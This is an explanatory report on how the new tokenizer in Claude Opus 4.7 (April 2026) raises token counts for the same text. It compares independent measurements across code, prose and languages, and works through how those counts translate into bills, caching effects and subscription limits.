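# Claude Opus 4.7's new tokenizer and its effect on what users pay

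## How token billing works and what Anthropic changed in April 2026

Providers of large language models bill by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 and kept the list price of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, which was $5 per million tokens a customer sends to the model and $25 per million tokens the model writes. Opus 4.7 also came with a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before the model processes it. The new tokenizer splits the same text into more tokens than the old one did, so a customer pays more to send the same document to Opus 4.7 than to Opus 4.6.

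Anthropic disclosed the tokenizer change on the day it released Opus 4.7. It is harder to establish how much the change added to users' bills, what they got in return, and whether it widened Anthropic's profit margin, partly because the company changed other things at the same time.

### Tokens and tokenizers

A language model computes with numbers, so a tokenizer first has to turn text into a list of them, one number per token. In Anthropic's *Tokens*, a lesson for users, the company splits the sentence "The tokenizer rocks." in three ways:

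| Size of the pieces | Split | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single characters | T, h, e, (space), t, o, k and so on | 20 |
| Words and parts of words | The, token, izer, rocks, and the period | 5 |
| Whole words | The, tokenizer, rocks, and the period | 4 |

Splitting text into whole words gives the shortest list of tokens, but the model then has to learn an enormous vocabulary to cover rare words such as "tokenizer". Most tokenizers therefore use both words and parts of words. At a fixed price per token, the same sentence would cost four times as much split into characters as it would split into five tokens.

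Many makers of language models build their models' vocabularies with byte-pair encoding. As *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes it, the procedure starts with single characters as the only tokens. It counts how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in a large body of training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a size the designers chose beforehand. To split a new text, the tokenizer starts from the characters and joins neighbors wherever the joined string is in the vocabulary. If "He" is the only multi-character piece of "Hello" in the vocabulary, the word becomes four tokens: He, l, l, o.

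Strings that were common in the training text thus take few tokens and rare ones take many, which can have a large effect on price. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, compared sentences with the same meaning across languages and found that Amharic cost about 7.4 times as much as English with OpenAI's GPT-5 tokenizer, at the same price per token.

Anthropic has not published the new tokenizer's vocabulary, so outsiders cannot confirm that the company built it by byte-pair merging. Several other developers have released theirs, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) links those releases to transparent billing, because a customer who has the vocabulary can recount the tokens on an invoice. For Claude, Anthropic offers a counting service that takes a text and a model name and returns only the total number of tokens, without showing where the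 text is split.

An unofficial program called *ctok* reconstructs the tokenizers from such totals. In its reconstruction, "hello, world" makes three tokens under the old tokenizer and four under the new one, which has no single piece for "hello" and uses "h" and "ello" instead. The reconstruction contains 48,813 pieces for the old vocabulary and 15,283 for the new one, and a smaller vocabulary would explain why text breaks into more pieces. Its totals matched Anthropic's on all 250 test documents that its makers had kept out of the reconstruction. Exactly where the text splits is less certain, since different splits can give the same total.

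The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* that, as far as he could tell, Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model to change the tokenizer. The groupings in *ctok* are consistent with this as far back as Claude 3. Before Opus 4.7, developers could reuse a cost estimate from one Claude model for the next and adjust only for the list price.

Customers also could not use the new model with the old tokenizer. A model learns what each numbered token means during training, and, as Anthropic explains, nobody can change the vocabulary afterward. Customers who wanted the old token counts had to stay on Opus 4.6, which Anthropic continued to sell.

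### From tokens to a bill

Anthropic sorts tokens into classes and sets a price for each. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), the price list in force from 12 May, has the same standard prices for both models, in dollars per million tokens:

| Class of token | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Cache write, five minutes | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| Cache write, one hour | $10.00 | $10.00 |
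| Cache read | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Output | $25.00 | $25.00 |

A bill is the number of tokens in each class times the price of that class, summed. For a customer who uses the five-minute cache:

bill = (5.00 × input + 6.25 × cache writes + 0.50 × cache reads + 25.00 × output) ÷ 1,000,000

The cache classes apply to text that is sent repeatedly. With each new message, the customer's software resends the whole conversation, along with any instructions and documents. Prompt caching stores that text on Anthropic's side. Storing it costs a quarter more than plain input, and each later read costs a tenth of the input price. Text that a session sends three times within the five-minute cache window costs $7.25 per million tokens with caching (one write and two reads) and $15 without. Caching matters most for agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which rereads its context on each of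 the many turns in a task.

Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the example of a one-hour coding session on Opus 4.8, a later model with the same prices as Opus 4.7. The session uses 10,000 fresh input tokens (5 cents), 40,000 cache reads (2 cents) and 15,000 output tokens (37.5 cents). The tokens cost 44.5 cents in total, and running time adds a separate charge of 8 cents. Output accounts for 84 percent of the token cost, though it is less than a quarter of the tokens.

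The token ratio is the number of tokens in a text under the new tokenizer divided by the number under the old one. If every class of token grows by the same ratio and list prices don't change, the effective price, which is what a user pays for the same text, grows by that ratio too. At the unchanged list price of $25 per million output tokens, a ratio of 1.35 raises the cost of text that used to be a million output tokens from $25 to $33.75. Caching doesn't prevent the increase, because the discount applies to the price of each token and the same stored text now takes more tokens.

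A real bill may not rise in line with the ratio, because the amount of text the model writes varies. Suppose that in Anthropic's example the input and cache-read tokens rose by a factor of 1.35, but Opus 4.7 wrote shorter answers, so its output stayed at 15,000 tokens. The session would cost 2.45 cents more, a rise of 5.5 percent. If the answers contained as much text as before, output tokens would also rise by a factor of 1.35, and the session would cost 35 percent more.

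Anthropic also halves its prices for work that can wait (batch processing), adds 10 percent for processing only within the United States, and negotiates discounts with large customers. These adjustments change the bill, but they don't change the percentage increase from the tokenizer as long as they are the same percentage for both models.

### What Anthropic announced

In its announcement, Anthropic called Opus 4.7 "a direct upgrade to Opus 4.6" and named two changes that affect token use. The new tokenizer "improves how the model processes text", but the same input can become roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the content type. The model also thinks more at higher effort levels, particularly on later turns of agentic work. This makes it more reliable on hard problems but produces more output tokens.

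The stated range runs from no change to 35 percent more tokens, and the announcement doesn't break it down by type of content, so a law firm or a software company could not look up which end applied to them. Anthropic later wrote "up to 35% more tokens for the same fixed text" in its price documentation, which drops the "roughly" and reads more like a maximum. Independent counts soon exceeded 35 percent for some kinds of text.

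A later version of Anthropic's *Pricing* allows a small check of the stated range. When a developer gives the model a tool, a description of the tool goes into the input, and *Pricing* lists how many tokens two of these descriptions take. The one for running shell commands takes 244 tokens on Claude 4.6 and earlier models and 325 on Claude 4.7 and later ones, a ratio of 1.33. The one for the text editor takes 745 and 974, a ratio of 1.31. Both ratios are near the top of the stated range, assuming Anthropic didn't change the wording. But these are short technical texts, and the ratio may be different for ordinary prose.

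An effort level is a setting that controls how much the model thinks and writes. Opus 4.6 had four levels (low, medium, high and max), and Opus 4.7 added "xhigh" (extra high) between high and max. Anthropic made xhigh the default in Claude Code for all plans. *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), published the same day, said that existing users who had never set a level manually would move to xhigh automatically. It recommended xhigh for most coding, high for people who wanted to spend less without a large drop in quality, and max only for hard problems where cost does not matter.

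Anthropic reported a favorable net effect on token use in an internal coding evaluation, but recommended that customers measure the difference on real traffic. Its *Model Migration Guide* tells developers to run a representative sample of prompts through the counting service again and warns, "do not apply a blanket multiplier". It also advises them to raise any limits on answer length, because the same number of tokens now holds less text.

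Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7, migration advice* (2026) opened by warning that the upgrade "may burn more tokens". Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* reported the change to the default level of reasoning and added that the release followed weeks of complaints that Opus 4.6 had quietly become worse. Before-and-after comparisons therefore need care, since some users were already unhappy with Opus 4.6.

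### Three changes on one day

Many users faced three changes at once: the new tokenizer, more thinking at a given effort level, and a new default effort level in Claude Code. The tokenizer produces more tokens from the same text, in every class of token. More thinking adds new text, and Anthropic bills the tokens a model writes while reasoning before its answer as output. Output is the most expensive class, with one output token costing as much as 50 cache-read tokens. The new default moved people who had never changed the setting to a level where the model thinks and writes more.

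These effects multiply. Suppose a reply that took 1,000 output tokens on Opus 4.6 now contains 30 percent more text, including thinking, and the token ratio for that text is 1.2. The reply now takes 1,560 tokens, and the customer can't tell from the invoice how much of the 56 percent increase came from each cause. Reading the thinking is little help, because Opus 4.7 leaves it blank unless the developer requests it, and then returns only a summary. Isolating the tokenizer's effect requires counting the same text under both models. Invoices and costs per task combine both effects with any changes users made in their own work.

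The mix of changes differs by customer. Claude Code users who had not chosen their own setting got all three. Developers who call the model directly have to turn thinking on, as with Opus 4.6, and Claude Code's new default does not apply to them. For those who had thinking off and changed only the model name, the tokenizer was the main change to the bill. Changing the name also makes the old cache unusable, so the first request to the new model incurs cache-write charges again. In a short test, this one-time cost could be mistaken for a lasting one.

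Separately from the tokenizer change, images can use more tokens because Opus 4.7 accepts them at higher resolution. According to the *Model Migration Guide*, a full-size image can take up to about 4,784 tokens, compared with a previous cap of about 1,600. At the input price, that raises the maximum cost per image from about 0.8 cents to 2.4 cents. Customers who don't need the extra detail can shrink their images before sending them.

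Some changes in Opus 4.7's behavior reduce token use. Anthropic says the model gives shorter answers to simple questions, makes fewer tool calls and uses fewer subagents, which are additional copies of the model that handle parts of a task. It also reports that at low and medium effort, Opus 4.7 does better than Opus 4.6 at the same effort level, "sometimes with fewer tokens". So it is uncertain whether total token use rises or falls for a particular kind of work until someone measures it.

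### Who pays by the token

Only some of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, namely the developers and companies that use its Opus models through its own platform or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also offers the models to consumers and businesses through plans such as Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise. Customers who pay by the token could not avoid the effect of the new token counts by changing supplier, because the May price list shows the same standard global rate for Opus 4.7 in all four places, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

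Individual subscribers on Pro and Max pay a flat fee, which a new tokenizer does not change. But it can reduce how much work fits into the plan, because token counts also determine how soon a user reaches a usage limit. If the limit stayed at the same number of tokens and the new tokenizer produced 1.35 times as many tokens for the same text, only 74 percent as much text would fit. Some Claude Code users have subscriptions and others pay per token, so the same work may lead to an earlier cutoff for subscribers and a larger bill for the others.

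### The report of May 2026

*Anthropic is about to become the first profitable AI lab*, a May 2026 article in The Decoder that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, suggests that Anthropic gained from its users' higher bills. Its summary says "A new tokenizer makes Opus 4.7 more expensive for users." The next sentence begins "At the same time" and reports that Anthropic cut its computing costs to 56 cents per dollar of revenue. The body of the article gives 56 cents as the figure expected for April to June, down from 71 cents in the first quarter.

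Under the heading "AI usage is getting pricier, and Anthropic benefits", The Decoder described the tokenizer as a "hidden price driver" that made Opus 4.7 cost significantly more per request. It cited up to 47 percent more tokens for the same text, a calculated increase of roughly 20 to 30 percent for an example session of 80 rounds, and an increase of 12 to 27 percent in real-world costs for prompts over 2,000 tokens. "Hidden" is fair in that the list prices had not changed, but less fair in that Anthropic had disclosed the tokenizer change in its announcement and given a range for its effect.

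The Decoder credited Anthropic's efficiency to cheaper chips, which the company gets through deals with its investors Google and Amazon, and to the absence of a large free consumer business. It did not write that the tokenizer lowered the compute ratio, Anthropic's spending on computing per dollar of revenue, but the heading and the pairing of the two subjects could lead readers to connect them. The connection is possible in principle. The release came in the third week of the quarter in question, and the ratio falls if customers pay more for the same text while the cost of processing it rises by less. But more tokens normally take more computing, so some of the extra money may have gone into serving them.

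## Counts of the same text under the old and new tokenizers

The tokenizer is the easiest of Anthropic's April changes to measure on its own. A developer sends the same text to the company's free token-counting service twice, once for Opus 4.6 and once for Opus 4.7, and divides the second count by the first. The model writes no reply, so thinking and effort level don't affect the result. Apart from a few tokens that wrap every message, any difference comes from the tokenizer. Developers were publishing these counts within two days of the release.

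### Prose, code and instructions

The developer Abhishek Ray published one of the first sets in *I Measured Claude 4.7's New Tokenizer* (2026). His average token ratio on real content from Claude Code was 1.325, which The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* described as somewhat in line with Anthropic's range of 1.0 to 1.35. Technical documentation went past the range, at 1.47. So did a CLAUDE.md file, at 1.445. Developers keep their standing instructions for Claude Code in that file, so its text goes into the context of every session. (Ray also priced a sample coding session and ran a 20-prompt test of instruction following.)

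In July, Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* gave a second set of counts. Playcode sells an AI website builder, and it counted 16 samples, including its own agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. It compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8, which also has the new tokenizer. The two sets overlap enough to check one against the other:

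| Kind of text | Ray | Playcode |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | 1.47 | |
| CLAUDE.md instruction file | 1.445 | |
| Agent's system prompt | | 1.39 |
| TypeScript | 1.36 | 1.31 |
| Rust | | 1.29 |
| Python | 1.29 | 1.23 |
| JavaScript | | 1.20 |
| English prose | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| JSON | 1.13 (dense data) | 1.26 (tool schema) |
| HTML | | 1.15 |
| Chinese and Japanese | about 1.01 | |

The two are within 0.06 of each other on TypeScript and Python but far apart on English prose. That gap casts doubt on Ray's observation, as reported by The Decoder, that token counts rise more for code than for prose. In Playcode's samples, the count rose more for the prose than for any of the program files.

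Ray's and Playcode's English prose samples had similar numbers of characters per token under the old tokenizer but differed more under the new one. Ray's prose went from 4.33 characters per token to 3.60. Playcode's 2,115-character sample went from 476 tokens to 636, or from 4.44 characters per token to 3.33. Ray's TypeScript fell from 3.66 to 2.69. The token count for Ray's technical documentation, also in English, rose by 47 percent. "English prose" seems too broad a category for a single ratio, and a result from one sample may not apply to another.

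In Playcode's counts, text that the old tokenizer split into long tokens tended to grow the most, though the pattern is rough. The prose and the system prompt averaged about four characters or more per token under the old tokenizer, and their token counts rose by 34 and 39 percent. The HTML, JavaScript, Python and Rust files averaged fewer than three, and their counts rose by 15 to 29 percent. One would expect this if the new vocabulary has fewer long tokens, as the unofficial reconstruction in *ctok* indicates. Brackets, indentation and short symbols were already close to one token each, so the new tokenizer had less to break up.

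The mix of text also affects the average ratio calculated from such a table. If each of the eight English and code samples in Playcode's column counts equally, the average is 1.27. Dividing their total tokens under the new tokenizer by their total under the old one gives 1.33, because the system prompt accounts for more than half the tokens and has the highest ratio. Bills depend on total tokens, as in the second calculation. Playcode's headline figure for the increase on code, about 29 to 32 percent, covers only TypeScript and Rust. The increases for its Python, JavaScript and HTML files were smaller.

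### A system prompt, a PDF and some images

Willison added a comparison feature to his token counter four days after the release and tried it on the system prompt for Opus 4.7. The text took 5,039 tokens under the old tokenizer and 7,335 under the new one, or 1.46 times as many. He therefore expected the model to cost around 40 percent more.

His text was a single document, but its ratio is close to the 1.445 for Ray's CLAUDE.md file and not far above the 1.39 for Playcode's system prompt. All three texts are instructions to a model, with ratios above 1.35. Three documents are too few to establish a rule, but an agent rereads this sort of text on every turn, so budgeting for it at the average ratio would be unwise.

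Willison also tested a text-heavy, 30-page PDF, which went from 56,482 tokens to 60,934, a ratio of only 1.08. He didn't explain why the ratio was lower than for plain text. The count for a PDF may include an image of each page along with the text. The old total was nearly 1,900 tokens per page, and the increase was 148. If the text on a page took about 500 tokens and grew by 30 percent, while the image stayed the same, the increase would be about 150 tokens, close to what he saw. Someone who mainly sends PDFs could see a much smaller percentage increase than someone who pastes in the same words.

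In Willison's image test, a screenshot of 3,456 by 2,234 pixels took 1,578 tokens on Opus 4.6 and 4,744 on Opus 4.7, or 3.01 times as many. A small image, 682 by 318 pixels, took 310 and 314 tokens. He concluded that the threefold rise came entirely from the higher resolution that Opus 4.7 accepts. The limits on image size support his conclusion. Both screenshot counts are just under each model's token cap for a single image. Anthropic gives the new limit as 2,576 pixels on the long edge, which allows more than three times as many pixels in total as before, so Opus 4.6 would have had to shrink the screenshot much further than Opus 4.7 did.

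The small image shows that the tokenizer has almost no effect on the price of images. Users can avoid the higher cost of large images by shrinking them, but they have no similar way to avoid the higher cost of text.

### Counts from the public

*About Tokenomics*, by Bill Chambers, describes a public tool that collects token counts from anyone who uses it. Visitors paste in a conversation, a system prompt or any other text, and the tool sends it to Anthropic's counting service for both models. It then shows the difference in tokens and cost, and keeps only anonymous totals. The Decoder reported an average increase of 37.4 percent across 483 submissions.

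That average has fallen from about 45 percent to 37.4 percent. On 18 April, two days after the release, anabranch (2026) shared the earlier result on the forum Hacker News in *Opus 4.7 to 4.6 Inflation is ~45%*, added that token counts for small prompts could more than double, and guessed that the figure might fall with longer texts. The average could change without Anthropic changing anything, because different people pasted in different texts.

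Small prompts can distort an average like this one. A few extra splits can double a ten-token prompt, but the ten additional tokens cost only 0.005 cents at the input price. Suppose one visitor submits such a prompt and another submits a 10,000-token document with a ratio of 1.3. The average of the two ratios is 1.65, but the two texts together take only 1.30 times as many tokens as before. If the tool's average weights each submission equally, it may overstate what people pay.

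Visitors also decided for themselves whether to use the tool. Someone who has just noticed a higher bill has more reason to paste in a prompt than someone who hasn't, and readers of a programmers' forum probably submit more code and agent instructions than a law firm or a newspaper would. Chance affects 483 submissions less than it affects a test of one document, but collecting more from the same kind of visitor would not remove this bias. The 37.4 percent figure therefore describes only the text that visitors pasted in and can't serve as an estimate for Anthropic's customers as a whole.

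Leaving out the model's replies isolates the tokenizer's effect on a given text. Several people on the forum objected that replies might be shorter on Opus 4.7, and they are right that the comparison therefore can't show how the total bill changes.

### German rose and Chinese did not

Two studies from the second half of 2026 extend the evidence to other languages and to other companies' models. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested how well models handle the grammar of 30 languages and also measured the models' tokenizers. For each language, the researchers joined 100 test sentences into a single message, sent it to each model, and divided the number of characters by the number of input tokens the provider reported. Joining the sentences kept the fixed overhead of a request to a few percent of the total.

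English averaged 4.2 characters per token on Claude 4.5 and 4.6, and 3.1 on Claude 4.7 and 4.8. The same English text therefore takes about 1.35 times as many tokens on the newer models, or between 1.32 and 1.39 times allowing for rounding. This ratio matches Playcode's prose sample but not Ray's.

For other languages, the study gives a multiplier, which is the number of tokens per character relative to English under the same tokenizer. Dividing the English figure by the multiplier recovers the characters per token for each language. Comparing the old and new results then gives the token ratio:

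| Language | Multiplier, old | Multiplier, new | Characters per token, old | Characters per token, new | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 1.35 |
| German | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| Thai | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Japanese | 4.1 | 3.0 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Korean | 4.6 | 3.4 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Chinese | 4.7 | 3.4 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
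| Khmer | 4.7 | 3.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.01 |
| Tigrinya | 6.2 | 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

The last column is approximate because the published multipliers have only one decimal place. The actual value could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 1.6 for German and from roughly 0.93 to 1.03 for Chinese.

English and German, which use the Latin alphabet, take about a third to a half more tokens under the new tokenizer. The six languages in other scripts take about as many as before, which fits Ray's ratio of 1.01 for Chinese and Japanese. Rounding can't explain a difference this large. The counts for these six languages probably changed little because the old tokenizer already used about one token or more per character in their scripts, so there were few long tokens that the change could remove. Users of these languages avoided the increase, but they were already paying more per character than anyone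 else in the table.

### Why a lower ratio to English can mislead

The multipliers compare each language with English, so they don't show how much a language's own token count changed. The same Chinese sentences take practically the same number of tokens under Opus 4.7 as before, so Chinese did not get cheaper. Its multiplier fell from 4.7 to 3.4 because the English count rose by about 35 percent. German text takes around 45 percent more tokens, but its multiplier rose only from 1.4 to 1.5 because the English count rose too.

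At $5 per million input tokens, a million characters of English cost $1.19 under the old tokenizer, at 4.2 characters per token, and $1.61 under the new one, at 3.1. A million characters of Chinese cost about $5.50 under either. The gap between the languages narrowed, but neither became appreciably cheaper. Burkert and colleagues warn in a note to their table that the new Claude tokenizer is less efficient, including in English.

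*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted tokens in 1,997 sentences of English news and in professional translations of them. French took about 1.57 times as many tokens as English on Claude Haiku 4.5, which has the old tokenizer, and 1.45 times as many on the newest Claude models. If the token count for English text grew by 35 percent, this lower ratio means that the count for French grew by about 25 percent, so French also became more expensive, though by less than English.

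Serval tested the tokenizer that Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 share, but did not test Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 probably uses the same tokenizer, since Playcode got the same counts from Sonnet 5 as from Opus 4.8, and Burkert and colleagues grouped Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7.

Researchers can avoid the problem by dividing every count by one fixed number. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) and *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) both use the English count of OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer. The second paper's figures show how much the choice of baseline can matter. The Havon v4-256k tokenizer needs about 5 percent fewer tokens than Sarvam-1 for the same Marathi text. Yet Havon needs 1.33 times as many tokens for Marathi as for English, while Sarvam-1 needs only 1.08 times as many. Havon's ratio is higher only because it needs so few tokens for English.

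Serval's counts can be put on the same footing. In the table below, the first two columns divide each tokenizer's count by its own English count, and the last three divide it by the English count of OpenAI's tokenizer, which was 51,860 tokens:

| Tokenizer | French, own baseline | Chinese, own baseline | English, common baseline | French, common baseline | Chinese, common baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
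| OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-5) | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.26 |
| Mistral (Tekken) | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.04 | 1.36 | 1.45 |
| Claude (new tokenizer) | 1.45 | 1.15 | 1.62 | 2.35 | 1.86 |

Claude needs the most tokens in all three languages when all three tokenizers are measured against the common baseline. Its token count for Chinese is lower than the other two only when each tokenizer is measured against its own baseline.

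The table also shows why the two studies appear to conflict. On the new tokenizer, Burkert and colleagues found that Chinese uses 3.4 times as many tokens as English per character, while Serval found that it uses 1.15 times as many for the same content. A Chinese character carries more information than a Latin letter, so a Chinese translation needs far fewer characters than the English original. Serval's figure is the relevant one for estimating what a translated document will cost.

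### Claude beside other providers

Serval's English corpus took 84,000 tokens on Claude and between 52,000 and 54,000 on the six tokenizers from other companies. The French version took 122,000 on Claude and 71,000 on Mistral's tokenizer. Burkert and colleagues found a similar gap, with English averaging 3.1 characters per token on the new Claude tokenizer and about 4.2 to 4.8 on the others they tested, including Claude's old one.

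Claude's old tokenizer already needed about 14 percent more tokens than OpenAI's current one for the same English sentences. OpenAI's averaged 4.8 characters per token. Claude's new tokenizer, introduced in April 2026, needs about 55 percent more tokens than OpenAI's. The old one was at the inefficient end of the normal range, level with a tokenizer from ByteDance, and the new one is well outside that range.

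The gap between OpenAI's tokenizer and Claude's old one was wider on code. Playcode's TypeScript file takes 681 tokens on OpenAI's tokenizer, 898 on Claude's old one and 1,178 on Claude's new one. Claude's old tokenizer used 32 percent more tokens than OpenAI's, and the new one used 31 percent more than the old. These increases compound to the headline difference of 73 percent, so attributing all of it to the April change roughly doubles that change's effect.

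These comparisons are useful for choosing between providers, but working out how much more Opus 4.7 costs than Opus 4.6 requires a comparison within Claude. They also show why it is unreliable to choose a provider by the lower price per million tokens, a common shortcut. If two models both cost $5 per million input tokens and one needs 1.62 times as many tokens for English news, its input costs 62 percent more for the same articles. Serval therefore recommends comparing prices per document.

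### How reliable the counting service is

Nearly all of these results depend on token counts that Anthropic supplies. Somide left Claude out of a study of African languages for that reason, arguing that nobody can independently audit a tokenizer when the company releases counts without the vocabulary. The objection is fair if the aim is to learn why a text splits as it does, but it matters less for cost, because customers pay according to those counts.

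Sources disagree about how exact the counting service is. Playcode says Anthropic bills against the service's totals, while Serval notes that Anthropic describes them as an estimate. Burkert and colleagues took their numbers from requests that the models processed, so their results can be used to check the service. Their English ratio of about 1.35 is close to the 1.34 that Playcode got from the service, though the texts were different. The estimate therefore seems unlikely to be wrong enough to change the conclusions.

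Short texts need more care because the tokens that wrap each message make up a larger share of the count. Serval sent sentences one at a time, so he had to subtract those tokens. He sent seven texts once, twice and three times over, and worked out that the wrapping took 7 tokens. An earlier draft had subtracted 8, which made Claude's count about 2 percent too low for an average English sentence of about 42 tokens. The error would not have been noticeable on a document of several thousand tokens.

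### Anthropic's stated range

The lower end of Anthropic's range, no increase, is well supported. Different people using different texts found that token counts for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and several other languages barely changed.

The upper end, 1.35, is too low if read as a maximum. Ray's technical documentation (1.47) and CLAUDE.md file (1.445), Willison's system prompt (1.46) and Playcode's system prompt (1.39) all exceed it. Ray's TypeScript slightly exceeds it, and German probably does too. People ordinarily send such text to coding agents, and Anthropic could have found similar cases by counting tokens in a few of its own documents, which include the system prompt Willison tested. The announcement says "roughly", which is a more reasonable description of 1.36 or 1.39 than of 1.47.

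A customer who budgeted for 1.35 and sent only text like Ray's technical documentation would, however, have gone only about 9 percent over budget. For mixed coding work, average measurements were close to the stated maximum, at 1.325 for Ray's Claude Code content and 1.33 for Playcode's English and code samples combined. *Claude Opus 4.7*, a page by the software vendor Morph, reports that Anthropic's documentation later described the increase as roughly 30 percent. That figure fits the counts for English text and code better than the stated range, whose lower end applies mainly to other scripts.

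None of the samples can show what share of Anthropic's customers had a ratio above 1.35. Ray, Willison and Playcode picked texts they had at hand, mostly related to programming, and usually tested one of each kind. Serval and Burkert et al. used larger or more systematic collections, but these contained news and sentences written to test grammar, which few customers send to Opus in large amounts. An average for all customers would have to weight each kind of text by how much of it they send. Records of real use could supply those weights. Summerville's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* uses such records from the model marketplace OpenRouter, but it compares the different requests people made before and after switching, not the same text under both tokenizers.

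## Bills calculated from token counts

Within days of the release, developers were using token counts to predict bills. Most multiplied the old bill by the ratio of new to old token counts. This method is accurate only if the model reads and writes the same text as before.

### Multiplying the whole bill

Chambers' public tool calculates cost from token counts, one prompt at a time. A commenter in Hacker News' *Anonymous request-token comparisons from Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7* asked whether the tool's "token change" and "cost change" were effectively the same. They are for a single prompt, because every token in it has the same price. The average cost increase of 37.4 percent therefore provides no information beyond the token counts.

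In the same discussion, a developer from Playcode applied the top of Anthropic's stated range to his company's whole bill: "$10,000 becomes $13,500." Based on Playcode's later token counts for English and code combined, the new bill would be about $13,300.

Willison based his estimate of around 40 percent on input alone, using a system prompt that took 1.46 times as many tokens with the new tokenizer. Applying the estimate to a whole bill assumes that the tokenizer also splits the model's answers into more tokens, and that the answers contain as much text as before. Summerville supports the first assumption. He saw the same increase in output tokens on OpenRouter, but notes that a change in the model's wording could affect his measure. The second assumption is less certain. If input makes up half of a customer's bill and the number of output tokens stays the same, a 46 percent rise in input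 tokens adds only 23 percent to the bill. Output tokens would have to rise by 34 percent for the bill to increase by Willison's 40 percent.

### Why caching leaves the percentage unchanged

For each of the four classes of token on a bill, let *s* be the share of the old bill, in dollars, that a customer spent on the class, and *r* the ratio by which its number of tokens grows. At unchanged list prices:

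new bill ÷ old bill = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + s₄r₄

The four shares add up to 1, so if every class grows by the same ratio *r*, the bill also grows by *r*, however much of the text comes from the cache. If the ratios differ, the bill grows by their average, weighted by spending.

This example assumes that a customer sends a million tokens and receives 20,000, and that every count then rises by 30 percent. The table omits the charge for cache writes to keep the arithmetic simple.

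| Share of sent tokens read from the cache | Old bill | New bill | Extra cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.50 | $7.15 | $1.65 | 30% |
| 90 percent, before and after | $1.45 | $1.89 | $0.44 | 30% |
| 90 percent before, 93 percent after | $1.45 | $1.71 | $0.26 | 18% |

Caching cuts the extra cost from $1.65 to $0.44, but the increase is still 30 percent. In the last row, the cached share also rises by three percentage points, which reduces the increase to 18 percent.

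Summerville wrote that caching "absorbs" most of the additional tokens, because in the longest prompts 93 percent of them were cache reads. Cache reads cost little, but so did most of the tokens already in those prompts. Caching lowers the percentage increase only if the cached share is higher among the additional tokens than among the old ones. His measured bills rose by less than the token ratio, so the mix of tokens or the amount of text must also have changed.

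One possible reason for a change in the mix is that Opus 4.7 can cache shorter prompts. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the minimum is 4,096 tokens on Opus 4.6 and 2,048 on Opus 4.7. Suppose a developer sends the same 3,000-token prompt ten times within a few minutes. On Opus 4.6, the prompt is too short to cache, and the ten requests cost 15 cents. On Opus 4.7, it grows to 3,900 tokens at a ratio of 1.3 but can be cached, so the requests cost about 4 cents, nearly three quarters less. This helps only customers who repeatedly send prompts in that narrow range of lengths.

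The mix of token types can also change in ways that raise the bill. Claude Code's cached history expires after a period of inactivity, and rebuilding it costs 12.5 times as much as reading it. Anthropic also warns that on most models, changing the effort level in the middle of a session makes the next request process the whole conversation again. When it launched Opus 4.7, Anthropic had suggested switching levels during a task to manage token use. With 114,000 tokens of history, one switch costs about 71 cents, compared with 6 cents to read the history from the cache. The lower effort level would have to save about 26,000 output tokens to make up the difference.

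### Ray's 80-turn session

Ray estimated that an 80-turn Claude Code session would cost $6.65 on Opus 4.6 and between $7.86 and $8.76 on Opus 4.7, according to The Decoder. The Decoder gave the increase as 20 to 30 percent, but the dollar figures work out to 18 to 32 percent.

A simple session reproduces all three totals. It starts with a fixed prefix of 6,000 tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions. Each turn adds a 500-token user message and a 1,500-token reply. The history grows to 160,000 tokens and averages about 80,000, so the model rereads about 86,000 tokens on an average turn, including the prefix.

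| Charge | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7, low end | Opus 4.7, high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cache write (prefix and first exchange) | 8,000 tokens: $0.05 | 10,000 tokens: $0.06 | 10,000 tokens: $0.06 |
| Cache reads, 79 turns | 86,000 per turn: $3.40 | 115,000 per turn: $4.54 | 115,000 per turn: $4.54 |
| User's messages, 80 turns | 500 per turn: $0.20 | 660 per turn: $0.26 | 660 per turn: $0.26 |
| Output, 80 turns | 1,500 per turn: $3.00 | 1,500 per turn: $3.00 | 1,950 per turn: $3.90 |
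| Total | $6.65 | $7.86 | $8.76 |

This is a reconstruction, and other inputs could give the same totals. The two ends of its range differ only in output. The low end keeps output at 1,500 tokens per turn, and the high end raises it by 30 percent, which adds 90 cents to the total.

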